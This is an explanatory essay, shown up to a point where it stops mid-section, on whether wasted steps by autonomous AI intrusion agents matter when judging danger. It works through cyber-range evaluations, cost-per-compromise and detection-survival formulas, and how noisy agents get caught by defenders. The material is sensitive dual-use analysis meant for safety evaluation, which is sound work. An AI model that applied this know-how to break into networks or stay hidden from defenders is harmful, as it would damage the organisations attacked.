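# Whether the path efficiency of AI intrusion agents matters for real-world danger

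## Path efficiency, cost, speed and noise

An AI intrusion agent is a language model with tools that tries to break into a computer network and reach a goal there without human help. In 2026 such agents began to complete whole simulated intrusions, though often inefficiently. They repeat work, follow dead ends and start again. People disagree about how much this inefficiency matters. Some argue that it is irrelevant because an attacker cares only whether the break-in succeeds and what it costs. Others argue that wasted steps leave traces that give intruders away, so an agent that can get through an unmonitored test network this way would fail on a network with active defenders. The answer affects how developers and governments decide that a model has become dangerous, since many of their tests have had no defenders.

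### Agents, ranges and attack graphs

These agents grew out of penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The model proposes an action, software carries it out on the target network, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. A run is one attempt at one target, ending in success, failure or an exhausted budget. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, analysed 28 such systems and tested five of them. They found that one class of failure had much the same cause whatever the underlying language model. The agents kept no running estimate of how difficult each line of attack would be, so they spent too much effort on poor ones and used up their context, the limited stretch of text a model can work from at once, before they finished. *AEGIS* (2026),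 a paper on training exercises for defenders, lists two related problems: agents repeat actions after losing track of earlier ones, and they have difficulty backing out of a failed attempt.

Evaluators test AI intrusion agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attackers or defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds its own and describes them as networks in which experts have arranged machines, services and weaknesses into a chain of attack steps. Evaluators previously used mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to find one hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved away from these puzzles because they were unrealistic, too simple, and bad at representing defensive monitoring.

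AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. AISI's Zero Energy range is harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

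An attack graph is a map of the possible steps for intruding into a network, showing what access each step needs and what access it gives. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) formally assigns each attack a set of capabilities the attacker must already have and a set the attacker gains. A route to the goal is a chain of steps in which earlier steps provide the capabilities that later ones require, and the shortest route has the fewest steps. MulVAL, a long-standing tool, builds attack graphs automatically from existing vulnerability data, though *AEGIS* notes that it doesn't check whether each weakness really works. Evaluators use a similar structure called an attack tree. The security company Irregular, which assesses AI models, uses trees that record each step's preconditions in its test suite, *CyScenarioBench*. One of the suite's metrics is how far an agent diverges from the best available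 decisions.

Measuring path efficiency requires knowing what the best decisions were. The designers set the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" themselves, but they set none for Zero Energy, where the purpose, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to find out whether models could discover a path in a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts. Unless somebody maps every possible route on a range like that, an evaluator can only compare a run with the best route found so far, and the run's score will drop if a later run finds a shorter one.

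Developers and evaluators use results from ranges to help decide whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability, a decision called a threshold verdict. OpenAI's framework has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, and it defines Critical partly in terms of hardened targets. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. It wrote that preliminary test results for Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. It later designated Astra Critical, which, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by OODA Loop, "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the model's release. A verdict therefore determines what protections a developer has to build and when the public gets the model. If the verdict is based on the wrong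 measurements, the developer could delay a model whose attacks any alert defender would stop, or release one whose attacks no defender would stop.

### Four quantities

Path efficiency is how close an agent's route comes to the cheapest route that would have reached the same goal:

path efficiency = cost of the cheapest route ÷ cost of the route taken

An agent that takes the lowest-cost route scores 1 for path efficiency, and one whose route has twice that cost scores 0.5. A failed run has no completed route, so an evaluator must either leave it out or count it as zero.

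One origin of scores like this is robot navigation. In 2018 a working group tried to bring order to the many incompatible ways in which researchers were testing robots that find their way through buildings. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a measure named success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

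Here N is the number of test episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot scores 0.5 if it succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. A robot that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.25. SPL is still in use. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats it as a key metric because it covers both success and efficiency.

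SPL merges success and path efficiency into one score, which is a drawback for intrusions. An agent that fails half the time but otherwise takes the shortest path could score 0.5, and so could one that always succeeds but takes twice as many steps as necessary. The first of the two opposing views holds that only the failures matter. Anderson and colleagues encouraged researchers to report other measures alongside SPL, including the time and energy a robot uses and its "infractions", such as bumping into obstacles. These measures have fairly direct counterparts in an intrusion.

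Energy corresponds to money, and most of the money spent on a run goes on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that its provider charges for. Cost per compromise also includes the money spent on failed runs. On Zero Energy, Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Providers charge for the tokens a model uses to think as well as those it uses to act, though only its actions reach the target.

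The median elapsed time from the start of a run to its end was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Times also varied widely between runs of the same model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The cost was between nine and eleven dollars an hour in all three cases, so on this range either time or cost could nearly stand in for the other. But the hourly cost depends on how the runs were set up. An operator could run many copies of a model at once and pay more per hour to finish sooner, or leave one idle overnight for almost nothing.

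Noise consists of the events an agent leaves in logs and sensors that a defender could notice. It is the hardest of the four to quantify. A failed login and an ordinary file access each add one log entry but are not equally suspicious, so some analyses give each action its own probability of detection instead of counting events. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) defines "noise discipline" as avoiding unnecessary actions that widen an agent's visible footprint. It scores success and stealth separately, and none of the eight models tested achieved both in more than 54% of runs. This definition comes close to assuming what the second view has to prove, because it treats an unnecessary action as a lapse in stealth whether or not a defender could distinguish it from normal traffic. The three language models that judged the runs also disagreed on noise discipline, though they agreed on the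 mishandling of stolen credentials.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents do not automatically become quieter as they become more skilled. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short single-skill challenges. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion.

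### The price of a step

Which path is most efficient depends on how each step is weighted, and several weightings are reasonable. The simplest counts every step equally. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) similarly measures an agent's "navigation efficiency" by the number of queries. An older design needed 112 to 165 queries on some of the test machines, and the new one cut that by 50 to 70%. These are queries to the language model, so reducing them saves money, but a defender of the target machine would not have seen them anyway.

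Paths can also be weighted by time, which can reverse their ranking. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) gives an example from robotics, where the shortest path may involve tight turns around obstacles and a longer curve can be quicker or use less energy. A third option is to weight paths by risk of detection. The lowest-risk route on the graph can be a long detour through places where nobody looks, and an agent that takes it is fully efficient by this measure.

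The same paper on completion time points out that SPL does not penalize a robot for pausing or turning on the spot, since neither makes its path longer. Counting steps on an attack graph has the same flaw. A failed login leaves the agent where it was on the graph, so the count omits it, even if the agent fails a thousand times. Counting every action would include failed logins, but the score would then depend on how finely the evaluator divides the agent's activity into actions.

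Scores of this kind are also hard to compare between networks. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that long paths leave a robot more room for error than short ones, so SPL cannot fairly compare test sets whose shortest paths differ much in length. Three wasted steps reduce efficiency to 0.67 on a six-step graph but only to 0.91 on a 32-step range. The paper adds that the average is noisy because success is all or nothing. With ten runs and a true success rate of 30%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Mythos Preview had ten attempts at "The Last Ones".

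A deeper problem is that the most efficient route is identified in hindsight, from a complete map of the network that the agent doesn't have. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that attack graphs assume full knowledge of the network, whereas a real attacker doesn't fully know how the target is set up or whether a given scan or exploit will work. Some researchers have therefore modelled intrusion as a decision under uncertainty, in which the attacker has only probabilities about the state of the network and updates them during the attack. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) describes one such model.

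In an invented example, two branches look equally promising at the start, but one reaches the goal in six steps and the other is a dead end after four. An agent without a map has to guess. Half the time it guesses right and scores 1. The other half, it spends four steps on the dead end before taking the right six, and scores 0.6. Even the best possible agent would average 0.8 here, although its four extra steps were sensible given the information it had. An agent that repeats a scan because the result has dropped out of context also takes extra steps, but only to recover information it already had. Plain path efficiency penalizes both kinds of extra step equally.

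In robotics, Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good SPL in reasonably complex places that a robot had not seen before, and they insisted that researchers report how much exposure a robot had to a place before the test. For an intrusion agent, the equivalent exposure would be a network diagram, an earlier run on the same range, or repeated training on the same type of network.

### Three runs through one network

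In an example with invented figures, the shortest route through a network's attack graph has six steps, and three runs through the network all succeed. A quiet step takes 20 minutes and leaves three log entries.

Run A takes six steps, but at one of them the agent makes about 4,000 failed login attempts before one succeeds. A simple script repeats the login attempts, so the model uses few tokens. The attempts take a little over ten hours.

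In Run B, the agent takes fifteen quiet steps. It uses valid accounts and passwords throughout and follows a longer route through systems those accounts are allowed to access.

Run C takes six quiet steps, after the model has reasoned for seven hours at great expense about what to do.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the graph | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Path efficiency (one unit per step) | 1.0 (joint first) | 0.4 (third) | 1.0 (joint first) |
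| Money | $40 (first) | $70 (second) | $900 (third) |
| Elapsed time | 12 hours (third) | 5 hours (first) | 9 hours (second) |
| Noise (log entries) | about 4,000 (third) | 45 (second) | 18 (first) |

No two of the four rankings agree. Each run ranks first on at least one measure and last on at least one other, though C does badly only on cost. A would rank as the most dangerous of the three if only success and cost mattered, but as the least dangerous if the main concern were detection by defenders, even though its route was perfect by step count.

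The efficiency scores also change with how a route is measured. If it is measured in log entries, the best route produces 18, C still scores 1.0, and A falls below 0.005. If it is measured in hours, the best route is six quiet steps with no long deliberation beforehand, which takes two hours, and C scores 0.22 and A 0.17. B scores 0.4 on every measure because all of its steps are alike. Evaluators who report "path efficiency" need to name the measure they used, because it determines how the agents rank.

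Something like Run B does happen, although real intruders are supposed to be in a hurry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams, which imitate real attackers to test an organisation. In one case (CISA, 2024), the team found unsecured administrator credentials on a government organisation's network, used them to move about freely and took full control of the Windows domain. Defenders did not notice the team at any point in the first phase. Valid credentials will not always keep an intruder that well hidden, and we cannot tell from a single case how often they do.

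The route with the fewest steps does not always succeed most often. *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) compared three attack strategies over 6,000 simulated runs. The strategy with the lowest step counts compromised its target in 80.9% of runs, while one that took account of firewall rules and worked through several machines in turn succeeded in 94.5%. Exhaustive probing succeeded in 80.0%, and some of its failures occurred because it triggered firewall blocks. The simulations show that a few more steps can make an attack more reliable, but they were very simplified, with runs that lasted hundredths of a second, so the percentages mean little for real networks.

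The table also doesn't show when the noise occurred. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a scheme for rating the difficulty of attack scenarios, works through an exercise modelled on APT29, a group that analysts widely attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attacker first trades stealth for speed across many victims, then switches to quieter tools and removes the noisy ones after judging one victim valuable. An agent that was quiet for days and loud in the last ten minutes might make the same total noise, but a defender's chances against the two would be very different. Irregular rates staying hidden at each step, separately from finding and exploiting weaknesses, so its ratings can at least show the change.

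### Hardened targets, defended targets, and what follows an alert

Whether Run A's 4,000 failed logins matter depends on whether the target is hardened or defended, two properties that are easily confused. A hardened target is a network with strong preventive controls, whether or not anyone is watching it. A defended target is a network where people or software detect intruders and respond during the attack. Many networks are neither, and some are both.

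Zero Energy was hardened. Zorz lists single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks suspicious programs. But the network was not defended in the sense used here, because it had no security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's alerts) and no human or AI to respond to an incident. The endpoint software is a borderline case because it can react to an attack by itself, but blocking one program is much less than detecting an intruder in the network and removing them.

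Hardened networks also vary in how well they are defended, so the statement that a model "beat a hardened network" does not show how strong the defenses were. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, yet Irregular found that the same model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. These results need not conflict. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly inside a simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

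On a defended target, an agent's noise hurts the attacker only if it leads to an alert, then detection, then a response. An alert is a record that a rule has fired, detection is a defender's recognition that an intrusion is under way, and response is what the defender does to stop or remove the intruder. Most alerts never lead to detection. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a security trade press article, reports that alerts related to AI use inside companies rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that analysts classified 94.1% of them as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks. "Noise" here means false alarms, which can hide an agent's real traces, rather than the traces themselves. The share will differ for other kinds of alert, but these figures show why an alert cannot be counted as a caught intruder.

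Run A would very probably set off an alert, since thousands of failed logins are relatively easy to write a rule for. Somebody would then have to read the alert, conclude that it is an attack rather than a broken program retrying an old password, and cut off the agent's access before the twelve hours are up. If any of these steps fails, the noise does not hinder the attack. Runs B and C might never trigger the rule, so defenders would have to find them some other way.

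Most published range results don't show how a race between an agent and active defenders would go. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI stated that its ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI promised future ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Eight months later, Zero Energy had security software on its machines but nobody to read the alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also urges evaluators to include active defenders rather than test only against passive targets.

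## The case that only success and cost count

On a network that nobody is watching, a wasted step costs an attacker money and time and nothing else. People who consider path efficiency irrelevant start from this fact. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attempts are cheap.
2. An agent doesn't tire, so its operator can keep it going, or start it again, for as long as the money lasts.
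3. A failed attempt costs the attacker little beyond the price of the run.
4. Targets are plentiful.
5. The danger an agent poses therefore depends on its probability of success in a run, p, and its cost per run, c.

The argument holds even if agents waste effort. Waste makes a run more expensive or more likely to fail, so it already shows up in c or p. An evaluator who also marked an agent down for taking a long route would count the same waste twice.

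### What p and c imply

Suppose an operator makes N runs at an average cost of c each. The bill is N × c, and about N × p of the runs succeed. Dividing the bill by the number of successes gives

cost per compromise = c / p

An agent that costs $100 a run and succeeds one time in ten costs $1,000 per compromise on average. An agent that costs $500 a run and always succeeds costs $500 per compromise, half as much.

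A second formula covers repeated attempts at one target. Each run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| p | Chance of success in 5 runs | Chance of success in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Cost per compromise at $100 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 | $10,000 |
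| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 | $2,000 |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 9 | $333 |
| 60% | 99% | over 99.9% | 4 | $167 |

A model with a 5% success rate fails all ten runs of a ten-run test about 60% of the time, and the evaluator may well conclude that it can't do the task. But an attacker with $5,900 could make 59 runs and probably get in.

The value of c should be averaged over all runs, because failed and successful runs rarely cost the same. A successful run stops at the goal, while a failed one may continue until it uses up its budget. If a success costs $50, a failure costs $100 and p is 30%, the attacker pays for an average of 2.3 failures before each success, for a total of about $283 per compromise. Using only the cost of successful runs would give $50 divided by 0.3, or about $167. The difference shrinks as p approaches 1.

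### Zero Energy

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The model solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and Thesis9 reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. The median costs were about $168 and $429, respectively.

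With p at or near 1, cost per compromise is about the average cost of a run. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would raise its figure from $429 to about $468. The median could understate the average, because a few very long runs can raise the average without moving the median. Twelve successes in a row also don't prove that p is exactly 1, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage the same streak about one time in twenty. But even at 78%, $168 a run comes to only $215 per compromise. None of these corrections is large enough to matter to an attacker.

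AISI also reported that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Some of those experiments presumably failed, and a path efficiency score would count the failures as waste.

Several limits of the test affect what p and c mean here. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results describe an attacker with an unrestricted model. For any other attacker, c should include the cost of getting around the safeguards. The configuration error mentioned earlier gave the models access to internal systems but no login credentials, and Thesis9 notes that AISI considered this equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network. The measured p is therefore closer to the chance of taking over a network after entry than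 to the chance of completing the whole attack from outside. If an attacker could get a foothold on only one network in twenty, the overall success rate could not exceed 5%. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Other differences from a real company have less obvious effects. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which may have slowed them down. No security team was responding, so the measured p includes successes that a defender might have stopped. Still, AISI said that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models.

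GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, so its measured p is zero and c/p is undefined. If p really is zero, no number of repetitions helps. But AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A measured p depends on the budget and instructions as well as the model, so a zero may only mean that the budget was too small.

### Buying progress with tokens

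The clearest evidence on budgets comes from "The Last Ones", an AISI range with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens. In these runs, the software around the model condenses earlier work, a technique called context compaction, so that the model can continue past its context limit.

Among models released up to February 2026, the number of steps completed grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Increasing the tokens from 10 million to 100 million raised the number of steps by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular skill to get this gain. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens,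 and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second range, an industrial control network called Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the office-computing part. A newer version, also called Mythos Preview, solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

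These results partly support the argument, because the operator of an agent that wanders can often still reach the goal by paying for more tokens. But they also show that the repeated-attempt formula can't be applied to tokens. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps. Ten such runs use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but each starts from the beginning, and most probably end about a third of the way through. An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones, and the short ones may be worthless on a long intrusion.

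Because agents on "The Last Ones" paid no penalty for setting off alerts, its results can't test the third premise.

### How cheap is an attempt?

The first premise holds only for some models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese models that anyone can download.

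Mythos Preview cost much more. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, examines Breunig's estimate of $12,500 per attempt. The estimate assumes that all 100 million tokens cost $125 per million, the list price for text the model writes. Text the model reads costs $25 per million, so Crosley calls the estimate a ceiling. If the model had only read text, the same number of tokens would have cost $2,500. Three of 10 full-length attempts succeeded, so each compromise cost between about $8,300 and $41,700 before any discounts. At an assumed $200 an hour, a human expert would charge $4,000 for the 20 hours that AISI thinks the attack would take. So in April the agent wasn't clearly cheaper than the expert. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was getting through a harder network for $168.

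A low price doesn't help if the model can't finish the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro could make about 71 runs for the price of one Opus run, but on "The Last Ones" it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind the leaders. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled a third of the way through. It had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so an evaluator who ranked models by their efficiency over those early steps would have put it first. That is good evidence against using efficiency as a stand-in for danger, at least when it is measured over only part of the route. AISI couldn't tell from the results whether the cheaper models lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

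The token bill also leaves out people's time. When AISI searched one of its own computing environments for weaknesses, a leading model found a multi-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Finding it took less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But AISI needed its most experienced engineers to judge which reports were important, and one method that had been easy to set up ended up taking the most human time. An attacker could skip some of this sorting by trying every finding on the target, which would carry little risk on an unwatched network.

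### Four hundred runs at one target

Most studies of AI intrusion agents run each model between one and ten times, which is too few to show how much results vary by chance. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four older models 100 times against a honeypot (a decoy server) with three deliberately vulnerable services. A run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three. The instructions and the surrounding software stayed the same throughout.

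| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Few failures |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Provider's service overloaded (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of turns (23 runs) |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | Stopped too early (52 runs) |

The same model could succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same task. An evaluator who gave qwen five runs would have had a 24% chance of seeing no successes. Even with 100 runs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way when the true success rate is near 50%.

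The reasons for failure matter more to the argument than the rates do. All 39 of Claude's failures occurred when its provider's overloaded service returned errors and Erdem's software didn't retry. The measured p was 61%, but an operator whose software waited and retried might have seen close to 100%.

The second premise, that agents don't tire, seems partly right. Erdem collected the data within a single period of about 60 hours, a pace no human tester would keep up alone. But an agent that doesn't tire can still stop early. In 52 of its runs, qwen declared the attack finished too soon, typically after exploiting one or two of the services. The low step counts in those runs were a sign of failure, because the model had left most of the job undone. The obvious remedy is to restart the agent, which costs little, and this supports the argument.

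GPT-4o-mini used 98 distinct strategies in 100 runs, while Gemini used 48. Gemini was also more successful, but two models are not enough to show that its consistency explains its success. Erdem's software intervened when a model repeated itself or stayed too long in one phase, so it cut short some wandering that would otherwise have been measured. The target was a single, deliberately vulnerable server, and stronger models have since replaced all four that were tested. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current agent would perform in a company network.

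### When one failure predicts the next

The weakest point of the formula for repeated attempts is its assumption that runs are independent. Erdem's qwen runs failed partly by chance, so another try had a real prospect of success. But an agent that lacks the ability to get past a particular control will probably fail there on the hundredth run as well.

If an agent's p of 30% is an average over many networks, it may be that the agent always compromises three in ten of them and never the rest. Ten runs against one randomly chosen network would then have a 30% chance of compromising it, while the formula gives 97%. An operator who spreads the ten runs over ten networks would still expect three compromises. Cost per compromise therefore stays at c/p here only if the attacker moves to another network after a failure.

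Published results include both patterns. On "The Last Ones", the same version of Mythos Preview succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so luck played a part. On Zero Energy, each model solved either all of its completed runs or none, which looks more like a difference in ability or budget. The same may be true of Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra had no success against "fully hardened" targets, and repeating the attempt there might only add cost.

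Dependence between runs can also help the attacker. RAND observed one AI model using the progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. If a failed run leaves similar progress behind, the next attempt might also be more likely to succeed. These benefits require the target to stay as the earlier agent left it. Evaluators who reset a range between runs remove them, so they could underestimate an attacker who returns to a network that nobody has cleaned up. A failed attempt that alerts the owner would instead make later attempts harder.

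### The supply of targets

An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can respond to a failure by trying someone else. Some attackers do hit many victims. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a campaign in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker using AI agents compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. Weak networks also appear to be plentiful. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the expected rise on "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" rather than on new methods of attack.

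If an agent succeeds in only 5% of runs and each run costs $100, running it once against each of a hundred similar targets would compromise about five of them for $10,000, though luck would determine which five. An attacker who needs one specific organisation can't use the other 99 and depends on repeated attempts at the same network, where it is most doubtful that the runs are independent.

### Waste that lowers p

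So far, wasted steps have mostly raised costs. They can also make a run fail without any defender involved, because every run has a limited budget and the model can hold only a limited amount in context.

Efficiency greatly affects p when the budget is tight, but makes little difference when it is generous. Suppose an intrusion takes ten useful steps, the budget allows 20 steps in all, and each step has an independent chance of being useful. The agent finishes in 98% of runs if that chance is 70%, in 59% if it is 50%, and in only 5% if it is 30%. Doubling the budget to 40 steps raises the 30% agent's success rate to 80%. A tight budget also affected GPT-4o-mini in Erdem's study, where 23 of its runs ran out of turns. If all 23 had succeeded with more turns, its success rate would have risen from 56% to 79%, though Erdem did not test whether they would.

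An attacker can buy more steps more easily than more context. Deng and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% once its context was 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. Repeated scans and dead ends fill the context with text the agent no longer needs. This leads to more mistakes, which add more of that text.

The same researchers examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five penetration-testing systems. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning and memory. In 18% of all failures, the agent lost information it had found earlier, such as credentials, and had to find it again or failed to log in. In 16% it committed too soon to one line of attack, and in 12% it kept exploring and never attacked. In the remaining 12% it completed individual stages but failed to connect them.

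Better tools would have resolved a smaller share of the failures in longer attacks. They would have resolved 68% of the failures on tasks that took one to three steps. On a practice network of five machines, where an attack needed five to ten steps in sequence, 79% of the failures would have persisted. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for long intrusions, which matter most for a company network.

Deng and colleagues then gave agents a running estimate of how difficult each line of attack was, so that they could drop poor ones sooner. The rate of planning and memory failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of failures from missing tools or knowledge didn't change. Their complete redesigned agent, which also had better tools and a separate store for what it had learned, took over four of the five machines on the practice network, compared with at most two for earlier systems. The experiment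 with difficulty estimates is better evidence that wasted effort was causing failures, because the complete agent differed from the earlier ones in several ways.

An agent that wastes fewer steps can succeed more often on a network that nobody is watching, which is a real objection to calling path efficiency irrelevant. Somebody who cares only about the success rate p and the cost c can accept this, because the improvement would appear in p. An evaluator who had measured p properly would learn nothing more about danger from the agent's route. Path efficiency would still help explain a low p and estimate how easily a developer could raise it. For example, a model that fails because it keeps losing its notes might succeed after one software update.

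The waste that Deng and colleagues studied may also matter less for newer models. The most recent models they tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they argued that larger models alone would not remove the planning problem. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra cost about two and a half times as much to run as GPT-6.2 Astra and took nearly three times as long, but it still solved every run it completed. By c/p, the two models are about equally dangerous, because an extra $261 is unlikely to stop anyone who wants to attack a company. The extra 27 hours would matter more if somebody were looking for the intruder. The formula would still hold on a monitored network, but AISI has not yet measured p under those conditions.

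## The case that wasted steps get an intruder caught

On a network with active defenders, an agent that takes five times as many steps as it needs gives them more to notice and more time to notice it. People who think path efficiency matters argue from there in four steps:

1. Extra steps leave extra events in the target's logs and sensors.
2. Extra events raise the chance of detection.
3. Detection comes before the agent reaches its goal.
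4. The defenders' response then stops the attack.

If all four links hold, an agent that wastes steps will succeed less often on a defended target. The argument fails if any link fails, and the chance of that grows with each weak link. If each link held in 80% of the attacks in which the earlier ones held, all four would hold in only 41% of attacks.

Detection would lower the success rate p. A test without defenders doesn't measure by how much, but the number of steps might help predict the size of the drop.

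Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) holds a version of this view. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) discusses attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", software for running AI agents that was originally designed for authorised security testing. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency says these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failure and cost little, but that their activity is noisy and therefore easy to detect. The exhaustive searching probably causes much of the noise.

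The NCSC is well placed to know, but it hears mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, so its sample would miss the quietest ones. The same post also reports incidents at organisations in several sectors, so being easy to detect has not always kept these agents out.

### Surviving n actions

The simplest model of the argument gives every noticeable action the same probability, h, of leading to detection. The intruder gets through one action undetected with probability 1 − h. If the actions are independent, it gets through n of them with probability

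chance of staying undetected = (1 − h)^n

The table compares an agent that needs 20 noticeable actions with one that takes 100 to reach the same goal.

| h | Undetected after 20 actions | Undetected after 100 actions | Actions after which detection is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |

At h = 0.1%, which would be a poorly watched network, the 80 extra actions hardly matter. At 5% they make a large difference, with the efficient agent surviving about one time in three and the wasteful one about one time in 170. At 20% efficiency helps little, because even the 20-action agent survives only about 1% of the time. The gap in percentage points is widest when h is about 2%, where the efficient agent survives 67% of the time and the wasteful one 13%.

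These values of h are only illustrations. A real company's h would depend on its sensors, its staff, the time of day and what the agent was doing.

In this model, small improvements in detection also hurt wasteful agents more than efficient ones. Doubling h from 1% to 2% cuts the efficient agent's chance by about a fifth, from 82% to 67%, and the wasteful agent's by almost two thirds. In a report on detecting attacks by AI agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, using modelling by the researcher Andrew Lohn, that a defensive barrier is worth having even if an agent can eventually get past it, because each new attempt gives defenders another chance to notice and remove the intruder.

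### Loud steps and silent ones

Many of an agent's wasted steps never reach the target. An agent that spends an hour repairing a broken tool on its own machine uses up tokens but creates no activity on the target network for defenders to detect.

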